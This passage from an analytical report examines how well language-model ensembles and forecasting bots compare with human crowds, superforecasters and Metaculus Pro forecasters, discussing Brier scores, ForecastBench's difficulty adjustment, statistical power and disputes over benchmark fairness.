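As the first section explained, this result is weak evidence of equality, and the follow-up test adds little because its margin of 0.081 is too wide. Schoenegger and colleagues set the margin at half a standard deviation of the Brier scores, a conventional "medium" effect in psychology. Brier scores vary a lot from question to question, so half a standard deviation is a large difference in average accuracy. With the spread they report, a test would need roughly 480 questions to have an 80% chance of showing equality within 0.03, assuming the two crowds really were equal.

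That estimate uses their method, which treats the two crowds' scores as separate samples. Both crowds answered the same questions, so a test on the difference in scores for each question would probably need fewer questions. Karger and colleagues use this kind of paired comparison on ForecastBench for that reason. They also mention the small number of questions as a limitation of the twelve-model study.

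The result is also weak evidence for averaging in particular, because three of the twelve models scored better alone than the ensemble did. GPT-4 scored 0.15, GPT-4 with Bing 0.16 and Bard 0.19. The twelve individual scores average about 0.23, so the median forecast did improve on the average model by about 0.03. But more than a third of that improvement came from limiting the effect of one very poor model, Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38. The other eleven averaged about 0.21.

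Averaging a good forecaster with a weaker one can easily give worse results than using the good one alone. Suppose one model typically misses by 10 points and another by 15. If their errors are independent, their average misses by about 9 points, so the weaker model helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average misses by about 10.9 points, which is worse than the better model alone.

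Averaging gave a reasonable score without anyone having to know in advance which model to trust. The best of twelve scores on 31 questions is partly luck, and the researchers found no significant difference between any two models except in comparisons with Coral. They described both GPT-4 and Claude 2 as frontier models, and anyone who had chosen Claude 2 would have scored 0.21, slightly worse than the median. There is little sign, though, that averaging was more accurate than the best single model.

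The human forecasts were also early. The researchers recorded the crowd's median at the end of the day they asked the models, or at the end of the second day if they had asked on the first. This was fair, since neither side had a large advantage in news. But the often-cited figure of 925 human forecasters includes everyone who made at least one forecast during the three months. Far fewer would have answered any one question by the time its median was recorded, as in the previous tournament.

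Schoenegger and colleagues also found that later human medians on the same questions were more accurate. They had recorded these for a second study, on whether models improve when they see the human forecast. The ensemble therefore roughly matched a volunteer crowd's first forecasts, which is a lower standard than matching the crowd's forecasts after weeks of news and revision.

### Fifteen models against a prediction market

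Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested a larger and newer group of models and got a much worse result. He gave 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, to 15 models without web search. Ten of the models were commercial, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and five were small enough to run on a local computer.

On the main set of 208 questions, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266. The market price just before the questions closed scored 0.098, but by then traders had much more recent information than the models. Douven therefore also used the price on 1 August 2025, around when the newest models' training data ended. That price scored 0.132, about half the models' score.

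The factor of two probably exaggerates the market's advantage. About three quarters of the questions had resolved by August 2025, so their last available price was the closing price. Most of the models were also trained on data that ended months earlier. If closing prices scored about as well on the resolved questions as they did overall, the market scored only about 0.23 on the questions still open.

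Douven's comparisons of single models with the market mostly avoid this problem for models with older training data. GPT-5.4's training data ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved. Its Brier score was 0.347, compared with 0.204 for the market price from that date. All 15 models did worse than the market price from their own cutoff dates, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times as high.

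The models did worst on 94 questions that resolved after all their training data ended, so they could not have memorised the answers. Their mean forecast scored 0.313 and their median 0.343, both clearly worse than always saying 50%. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, the mean forecast gave the higher probability to the one that happened 49.8% of the time, about what chance would give. Averaging can remove noise from a set of forecasts, but these contained almost no information about which events would happen.

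Douven argues that his result doesn't conflict with the earlier one because the human crowds were different. Schoenegger and colleagues compared their models with volunteers' forecasts from a single point in time. Douven used a prediction market, which he considers much harder to match because traders choose the questions they know about, bet repeatedly, and react to each other and to the news.

This can explain why one human crowd was harder to beat than another, but not why the models' own Brier scores differed, because those compare forecasts with real outcomes rather than with the crowd. The 2026 ensemble scored 0.313, worse than the 2023 ensemble's 0.20, even though most of its models were newer.

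The two studies' different prompts are a likely cause of their different results. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their models each question's background and resolution criteria, which included information about recent events and the exact conditions for a Yes. Douven gave his models a one-sentence statement and a date, and asked them to think briefly. Some of his models were also forecasting events more than a year after their training data ended, and his questions may have been harder. His study is good evidence that averaging can't make up for missing information, but weaker evidence of how well ensembles forecast when given a full question and current news.

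He also tried two more complex ways to combine the models. A logistic regression, which learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions, scored 0.241 on the 94 new ones, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both beat every individual model, so no individual model did better than always answering 50% either.

Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get more weight in the regression (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the gain came from differences in the models' errors, as crowd theory predicts. With only 15 models, though, the 0.48 correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

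Much of the gain may also have come from making the forecasts less confident. Douven found a formula using only two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, that scored 0.243. It applies the logistic function to the difference between their probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, so its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%. Moving every forecast to 50% would have improved the score from 0.313 to 0.25, and the formula improved on that by only 0.007. The regression did have some ability to tell true statements from false ones, since it ranked the true one higher 63% of the time.

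### When adding more models stops helping

Karger and colleagues included ensembles in the first round of ForecastBench because Metaculus had found that combining the forecasts of all its human forecasters worked better than combining those of only the best few. They gave news articles to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran each model with three prompts written by superforecasters. They then combined the nine forecasts for each question using, separately, the median, the geometric mean, and the geometric mean of the odds.

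On the full set of 1,000 questions, the three ensembles scored between 0.155 and 0.157. The best single model without access to human forecasts, GPT-4 Turbo, did better, scoring 0.143. The ensemble's three models also did better alone with a different prompt, scoring between 0.144 and 0.150.

The breakdown by question type suggests that something other than averaging caused these poor results. On dataset questions, the ensembles scored about 0.243, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%, although their member models scored between 0.162 and 0.186 alone. On market questions, the ensembles scored about 0.07, far better than any of the three member models did without human forecasts.

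ForecastBench replaces a missing forecast with 50% on a dataset question and with the crowd's forecast on a market question. An entry with only filled-in forecasts scored 0.250 on dataset questions and 0.048 on market questions. The ensembles' scores are so similar to these that many of their forecasts were probably missing. If so, we can learn little about averaging from the results, and the strong market score came largely from human forecasts.

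A smaller test that Karger and colleagues ran beforehand is more informative. On resolved questions from Halawi and colleagues' dataset, Claude scored 0.178, GPT-4o 0.207 and Gemini 0.214, for an average of 0.200. Combining their forecasts gave a score between 0.194 and 0.197, depending on the method, which was slightly better than the models' average but clearly worse than Claude alone. For a simple mean, an improvement of 0.003 would imply that the models' forecasts typically differed from their average by only five or six percentage points, leaving little error for averaging to cancel. Claude's lead may be partly due to leakage, since the newest models' training data extended past the dates when these questions resolved.

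Metaculus tested much larger groups in its spring 2026 tournament. It ranked 173 bots by their results on questions that only bots had answered, then formed teams from the top of the ranking and compared them with the Pro forecasters on 99 other questions. Choosing the teams on separate questions meant that a bot couldn't earn a place through luck on the 99 test questions.

As noted in the first section, teams of two to ten bots did slightly better than the top bot alone, and much larger teams did worse. The four-bot team scored best, but Metaculus cautions that the differences among the small teams were too noisy to show which size was best. Even the gain of about 2.5 points from one bot to several could be luck, since the ten-bot team's score had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The decline with larger teams was clearer, starting after ten bots and levelling off at around 50.

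In summer 2026, with a larger field, teams of 30 or more bots again did worse than the top ten. Wilson reports that the top ten scored −0.26 against the Pros, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. This means the top ten gave the actual outcome about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did, and the full group gave it about 11% less.

This is the opposite of what Metaculus had found with people, where the whole crowd beat the best few. One reason is that the larger teams were formed by adding lower-ranked bots, which lowered their average quality. Another may be that the bots made similar errors, since more than a third of the spring bots were Metaculus's own and shared a prompt. The team-size tests can't separate the two causes, because every larger team was weaker on average and also had more bots that were alike.

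Douven's models show the effect of quality on a smaller scale. On the main set of questions, the ten commercial models averaged together scored 0.254, and adding the five weaker local models worsened this to 0.266. On the 94 newer questions, where the commercial models had a much smaller advantage, adding the local models barely changed the score (from 0.312 to 0.313).

The Metaculus tests also understate how much averaging the best systems use, because a single bot often combines several forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most prize winners do this. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, aggregates over multiple runs, so the one-bot "team" was itself partly an ensemble. The highest-placed open-source bot, nostreambot, came 11th using the median of several leading models' forecasts. Its developer included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

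## Superforecasters against models on ForecastBench

The crowds that language models came close to matching in 2023 and 2024 were mostly volunteers and hobby traders. Superforecasters are harder to match, and ForecastBench is the only leaderboard that compares models with them. Its organisers reported that superforecasters were clearly ahead in 2024 and that models were probably level with them in July 2026. Both comparisons use the same human forecasts from July 2024, although the models in the 2026 comparison answered different questions.

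### The 2024 round

Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to use only questions that are still unresolved when the forecasts are due. Each night an automated system collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five publish data: ACLED (armed conflict and protests), FRED and DBnomics (mainly economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. The system uses templates to turn the data from these five into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month.

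In the original design, the system released 1,000 questions every two weeks, and developers had 24 hours to submit their models' forecasts, which is too little time for people to answer the questions by hand. Half of the questions combined two others and asked for the probability of each combination of outcomes, such as both events happening or only the first. Questions from the data sources asked for a probability for each of eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The results published in 2024 cover the first four dates, up to 180 days.

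The researchers also gave 200 of the single-event questions to the 39 superforecasters and to 500 members of the public recruited through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific. Each person received 20 questions. From about halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and answer more questions. Many evidently answered more, since the 200 questions received an average of eight superforecaster answers each, or about 41 per superforecaster.

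These were the main results on the 200 questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.096 | 0.076 to 0.116 |
| Public median | 0.121 | 0.101 to 0.141 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), with human forecasts supplied | 0.122 | 0.099 to 0.146 |
| Best model without them (also Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.136 | 0.113 to 0.158 |

The intervals overlap, but the superforecasters' lead over both the public and Claude was significant in a paired comparison (p < 0.001). The leading models of 2026 can't be compared with the superforecasters this way because the two groups answered none of the same questions.

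The supplied human forecasts were the crowd's probabilities on the market questions, taken ten days before the models' forecasts were due. They account for the whole difference between Claude's two scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, points out that the superforecasters saw these probabilities too. One wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The gap of 0.026 is therefore a fairer comparison than the gap of 0.040, which partly reflects information that only the humans had.

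The human lead grew when Karger and colleagues included the questions that combined two events. They had not asked people these questions, so they calculated the human answers from the single-event forecasts, treating the two events as independent. This should understate human accuracy, because a person could account for a link between, say, a recession and a fall in share prices. Even so, the superforecasters scored 0.076 on the larger set, the public 0.096 and the best model 0.130.

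### How the difficulty adjustment works

Each new model answers new questions, so a raw Brier score would favour whichever forecaster had the easier set. In October 2025 the institute therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score on it. The leaderboard then adds the average difficulty of all the questions to return the result to a familiar scale.

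For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of its market price. Suppose a group of people scored 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10, and a later model scored 0.07 on other questions where the market scored 0.06. The model has the better raw score, but the people beat the market by 0.02 and the model lost to it by 0.01. If the average difficulty of all questions is 0.08, the adjusted scores are 0.06 for the people and 0.09 for the model.

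The superforecasters' adjusted score is calculated the same way from their actual results. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. According to Dominus, they scored 0.0830 on these and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty at that time, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. This method treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question, and finds the numbers that best fit all the scores. Language models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who never answered the same questions. For example, if the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 in 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.02 in 2025, the method puts model B 0.01 behind the superforecasters.

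This works only if model A forecasts as well in 2025 as it did in 2024. Models tend to get worse at forecasting current events as their training data ages, and that decline could make later questions look harder than they are. Dominus notes that the institute excludes a model from the difficulty estimates more than a year after its training data ends. This reduces the problem, but it also prevents any single model from connecting the summer of 2024 with the summer of 2026. The comparison has to pass through several models, and each link adds some error.

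The market adjustment has a similar weakness, because it assumes that market prices are as accurate now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, and so harder to beat, the adjusted scores understate how good the newer models are. The scores overstate it if prices have become less accurate.

The mix of questions could also bias the results. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make a forecaster look more skilled. Correcting for the mix in the superforecasters' set changed their result slightly in their favour, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

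### Why scores from different dates do not compare

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These figures are not comparable with the raw scores from 2024. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, so the change in their score from 0.096 to 0.081 does not show improvement. GPT-4.5's 0.101 should be compared with the superforecasters' adjusted score of 0.081, not their raw score of 0.096.

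Adjusted scores from different dates aren't strictly comparable either, because the average difficulty changes as questions resolve. In March 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.086, slightly worse than in October, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The gap between two forecasters on the same date is more informative than either score alone.

That March the institute also changed the scale of its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argue that Brier scores are hard to understand because they are in squared units. They propose a Brier Index:

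Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On this scale, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50%, and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%. A forecaster would score 70.6% by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. The score is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

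Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index rewards honest forecasts in the same way as the Brier score, but withdrew the claim on 5 March. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 by saying so (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30), but 70 by saying 100%. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over hundreds of questions, because the index uses the square root of the average score.

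The index also changes with the average difficulty of the questions. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their results relative to the market stayed the same. The average difficulty on the leaderboard had risen by 37%. Comparing the humans' April figure with a model's August figure would have shown a human lead that was mostly due to this change in difficulty.

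### How the gap closed

Three institute posts show how the overall gap changed before the institute announced likely parity. The scores are adjusted Brier scores, and the projected date is when a straight line through the best models' results would reach the superforecasters' score.

| Date of post | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap | Projected parity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
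| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) |
| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | March 2027 (February 2026 to January 2028) |

By October 2025, models had clearly passed the general public. The public median had fallen to 22nd from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters ranked higher. GPT-4.5's score was 25% worse than the superforecasters', and its strong results on market questions came largely from copying the prices in its prompt. The institute's own tests gave models only a basic prompt and no news. Bastani and colleagues expected better-equipped systems to do better, and opened the leaderboard to outside developers to test this.

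Two outside systems, described by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, were soon tied for second place. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, built a longer process that broke questions into parts, searched for recent information and combined forecasts from two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. If the result differed much from the market price, another model reviewed it. This review alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the remaining gap.

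Bastani and colleagues estimated that the gap of 0.017 equals about a year of progress, based on the improvement from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for the version of Grok that xAI ran in October 2025.

In early July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasting startups were making large profits on prediction markets. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi's newest system was the strongest, with a p-value of 0.41 against the superforecasters. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had a p-value of 0.14.

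These tests were one-sided, and Cassi's leading system had the highest p-value, so a lower p-value presumably means that a system was further behind the superforecasters. If so, Cassi's system was almost level with them overall. The case for parity is weaker for xAI and DeepMind. If one of their systems were truly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still finish at least as far behind by chance about one time in seven. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

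The announcement came four months before the date the institute had projected in October and January, and eight months before its March projection. A version of the March projection based on the Brier Index had given May 2027. All of the 95% intervals included July 2026, but they were so wide that this is weak evidence for the method. Kučinskas and colleagues had warned that they fitted the line to only a few models and assumed linear progress when calculating the intervals.

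Part of the difference arises because the projections were for the date when the trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, and a system can become statistically indistinguishable from them before then. But Cassi's result suggests that progress had also sped up. Its leading entry dates from May 2026, seven months after xAI's October run. At the earlier rate of 0.015 a year, AI systems would have closed only about half of the 0.017 gap in that time.

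The first extrapolations, by Karger and colleagues in 2024, used measures of a model's general ability instead of dates. One predicted parity when a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, reached 1406. Another predicted parity when training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, reached about 6.5 × 10²⁶. The upper end of that estimate's interval was almost 900 times the lower end, which made the prediction hard to disprove.

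People expected later dates than the trend lines implied. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The July result doesn't settle these forecasts, because they were about beating the superforecasters, not just matching them.

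### The dispute over the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and owns the "Superforecaster" trademark, disputes the announcement. The institute also has an interest, because the result draws attention to its benchmark. A grant from Open Philanthropy supports the benchmark until mid-2027.

Good Judgment's main objection is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. The institute accepts the basic point, and one of its own caveats is that the comparison depends on an extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time." Bastani and colleagues had written in October 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters. Writing for Good Judgment in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch concludes that AI superiority is only an interesting hypothesis until both sides answer the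 same questions at the same time. That is a fair objection to claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters, but the institute claimed only that parity was likely.

The small number of human forecasts also makes the superforecasters' score uncertain. Half of their overall score comes from the 57 resolved market questions, and Dominus puts the 95% interval for their result relative to the market at −0.0354 to −0.0016. That is about 0.017 in either direction, which adds roughly 0.008 of uncertainty to the overall score even if everything else is exact. This uncertainty will shrink only as more of the 2024 questions resolve or if the institute surveys superforecasters again, not as more models are tested.

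Good Judgment also argues that the exercise did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The claim that they worked largely alone is at odds with Karger and colleagues' account, in which they could read one another's reasoning and discuss each question for about half of the nine days. But they did not work in organised teams, and Good Judgment cites randomised experiments in which teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment is right that the superforecasters could not revise their forecasts as news came in over the following months. Neither could the models, so this restriction doesn't obviously favour either side, although it leaves out a large part of what Good Judgment's clients pay for.

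Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic client order involves 16 or more. The extra people might matter less than the company implies. By the averaging formula in the previous section, if members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a group of 16 has a typical error only about 3% smaller than a group of eight. The reduction would be 29% if their errors were independent, but people who read the same news and each other's comments won't have independent errors.

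The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. Half of ForecastBench's score comes from questions about regularly updated data series, where models can look up past values and calculate base rates. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, while most of the company's client work involves forecasting a range of possible outcomes. Good Judgment also points out that developers can now study the question templates and data sources, which the superforecasters first saw in 2024.

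The institute agrees with some of this. Bastani and colleagues wrote that the benchmark measures only one part of forecasting ability and that superforecasters might keep their lead on more complex questions. The institute planned to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026 and add questions answered with quantiles, such as the value a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. These changes would address the predictable templates and the restriction to yes-or-no answers. But they would not make the questions much more like the ones Good Judgment's clients ask, and no ForecastBench result shows how models would do on the clients' questions.

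Some superforecasters in the institute's survey also warned that developers can keep entering systems until one passes the human score by luck. Dominus counted 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, and the best of so many is likely to have had some good luck. Early results can also be misleading. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, but three had dropped below them by April. By July, however, 17 entries were above them. Luck is a less likely explanation for that many high scores than for one, although several of the entries came from the same developer and probably made similar forecasts.

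### One model against a group

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), a reader called aog objected that the comparison set a single model against the median of a group of superforecasters. To remove the group's advantage from averaging, aog suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of superforecasters.

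This was a good objection to the October 2025 result. If the superforecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight of their forecasts would cut the typical error by a quarter. A typical superforecaster alone would probably have scored worse than the group's 0.081, and might have been no better than GPT-4.5 at 0.101. We can't tell from the published medians whether this is true.

The objection is weaker against the leading systems of 2026. xAI averaged eight forecasts, the same as the average number of superforecasters per question, and Cassi combined several models. The likely parity of July 2026 is therefore between a small group of superforecasters and a system that also combines forecasts, and it doesn't show that a single chatbot answer is as good as the superforecaster median.

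### The new superforecaster round

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Alexander talked to people at the institute before writing about the state of AI forecasting on 19 November, and he did not mention any results.

If superforecasters and current systems answer the same questions in that round, the institute can compare them directly for the first time since 2024, without relying on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design would only "reset the clock" on its flaws. The company wants a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and public and private decision-makers choose the questions. Hatch says Good Judgment has invited the leading AI companies to compete directly and that none has responded.

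## Professional forecasters against bots in Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a small contest of the kind Good Judgment wants, in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Since the third quarter of 2024, it has compared a team of bots with a team of its Pro forecasters six times. The Pros finished ahead every time, by about 9 to 20 points in the first four comparisons but by only 1.25 and 0.26 points in the two from 2026.

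### How the contest works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it to the bots after an hour and a half.

Ten Pros answered a random third of the questions and had three days for each. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days, so they could sometimes use news that had appeared after a Pro last checked the question. The Pros could read one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. In 2024, Metaculus also tried to limit the number of questions that closely matched one on another forecasting site or in a financial market, because bots could copy the answers from there.

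Metaculus picks the ten bots with the highest total peer scores for the bot team, counting only questions that the Pros don't answer. Using totals instead of averages keeps out bots that did well on only a few questions. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions, medians rescaled to total 100% for multiple-choice questions, and the average of the probability distributions for numeric questions. The head-to-head score compares the two combined forecasts.

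The rules were slightly different in 2024, when every question was yes-or-no and the bot team could have fewer than ten members. It had nine in the third quarter and one in the fourth, pgodzinai, which the software engineer Phil Godzin built in less than 40 hours. That quarter, Metaculus also gave the Pros questions that were a little harder and more uncertain than the rest.

### The six results

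| Season | Bots in team | Shared questions | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 9 | – | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | – |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 (two-sided) |
| First quarter 2025 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided), 0.0007 (one-sided) |
| Second quarter 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
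| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | – | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The summer 2026 interval is an estimate based on the score and p-value Wilson reports. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise.

The p-values are not all comparable because some come from one-sided tests, which check only for a lead by the Pros, and others from two-sided tests, which check for a lead by either side. When the Pros are ahead, the two-sided p-value is twice as large, so the spring 2026 figure would be about 0.49 in a two-sided test. Metaculus reported that the Pros' lead in the fourth quarter of 2024 was not significant, but a one-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

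Metaculus illustrated the size of that quarter's gap with a series of hypothetical events, each with a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who randomly says 30% or 70% for each event would score about −9 compared with one who always says 50%. By that standard, the 20-point loss two quarters later was large.

### What about 100 questions can show

A single lucky forecast can noticeably change the result of a contest this small. In late 2024, one question was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot Pgodzinai gave this a 3% chance, apparently because it used a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia. The Pros knew the value was $3.6 trillion and gave it a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite its mistake. Across 96 equally weighted questions, that adds 1.3 points to the average, slightly more than the Pros'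 lead in spring 2026.

The scores also varied less between questions. Their standard deviation fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026, so the spring interval is less than half as wide, although the number of questions hardly changed. The smaller spread suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike, which is a sign of progress separate from the average score. Some of the change could also come from questions whose answers were more obvious to both teams.

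With that much variation, the 2025 contest had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 12 points, and the spring 2026 contest had the same chance of detecting one of about 5 points. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points equally reliably would take roughly 1,700 questions, so neither 2026 contest could show whether the Pros still had a small lead.

Together, though, the two contests make a large lead unlikely. The average of the two scores, weighted toward the more precise one, is about −1 (95% interval: −4 to 2). At −4, the bots would have given the actual outcomes about 4% less probability than the Pros did.

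In spring 2026, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side had an even chance on every question. This doesn't by itself show that the Pros were more accurate, because a less accurate forecaster can win more often. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 90%. The second wins four times out of five, by 12 points each time, but loses by 69 points when the event doesn't happen. On average, the first scores about 4 points more. The Pros' many narrow wins could therefore come from bolder forecasts rather than more accurate ones.

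### Why the gap stayed open and then nearly closed

The bots' scores got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, but this may have been chance. Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true level could have been −15 all along, and all four intervals include that value. Even the largest change, from −8.9 to −20.03, has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09.

The falling ranks of two bots that Metaculus ran suggest that the other bots improved during this period. Metaculus entered a bot based on GPT-4o in every tournament and made only small changes to its prompt and news source. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. A similar bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell, but less steadily, from 13th to 42nd, 34th and 54th. These rankings are rough evidence because the field changed each time.

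Metaculus suggested that, even if the bots improved, the Pros may have kept their lead because the contest became harder for bots and because the Pros improved too. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and the bots did badly on the multiple-choice ones. But the new question types can't be the whole explanation, because on yes-or-no questions alone the bots scored −9.8 and −14.8 in the first two quarters of 2025, no better than in late 2024.

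The Pros also had time to practise as a team. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work together and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. This is plausible, but Metaculus had no fixed human standard against which to measure their improvement.

Cost may also have held the bots back. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the strongest models in Metaculus's tests in the first and second quarters of 2025, but most bot makers avoided them because they were expensive.

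The score rose from −20.03 to −1.25 in spring 2026, an improvement too large to be chance (p ≈ 0.0001). Starting from the lowest score exaggerates the change, but the spring result was also about 13 points better than the average of the first four scores, again far more than chance would explain.

The bots may have improved gradually, however. Metaculus published no comparison with the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and the tournament that began in January 2026, so steady progress would have produced the same results as a sudden jump.

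The bots also closed the gap sooner than Metaculus had expected. In September 2025, its chief executive, Deger Turan, estimated that AI would match top human forecasters by 2029 (The News International, *British AI startup wins human vs AI competition*, 2025). By February 2026, Metaculus (2026) was projecting that AI systems could pass its general community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. That projection was based on models running a standard prompt, so the near-tie by a team of more elaborate bots doesn't contradict it.

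### Individual Pros and individual bots

The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually on the shared questions. In the first two quarters of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, Pros took the top nine places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came 10th and 11th, just ahead of the last Pro. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

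In the spring ranking, the ten Pros had average peer scores between 18.6 and 25.3, with a mean of 22.6. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, and four other members of the bot team averaged between 12.9 and 19.3. Despite the bots' generally lower scores, their team finished only 1.25 points behind the Pro team, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros.

One likely reason is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts before making their own. Each Pro's forecast could already include some of the benefit of averaging, which left less to gain from combining the forecasts. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well a Pro would do alone.

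The ranking also penalises missed questions because it uses total scores. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2, higher than six of the Pros, but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The 95% interval for its true average is wide, from 11 to 35. Metaculus gives more weight to the team comparison because some bots in a large field will rank too high or too low by luck.

### The model and the system around it

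Metaculus enters its own simple bots to compare models, most of which differ only in the model they use. Each bot searches for news, runs a roughly 30-line prompt five times and combines the forecasts. The prompt has the model consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could be No or Yes.

At first, these bots did very well when they used the best models. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus ran four of them with the same prompt. The one using o1-preview averaged a peer score of 6.6, while the one using the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged −9.9. In early 2025, a simple bot using o1 won the tournament against 44 others. In the next quarter, one using o3 came second of 96.

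Panshul42 won that quarter with a more elaborate design. It wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, then made five forecasts using several models. Its total score was 5,899, against 5,131 for the o3 bot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most and that scaffolding (the prompts, tools and code around the model) brought only marginal gains.

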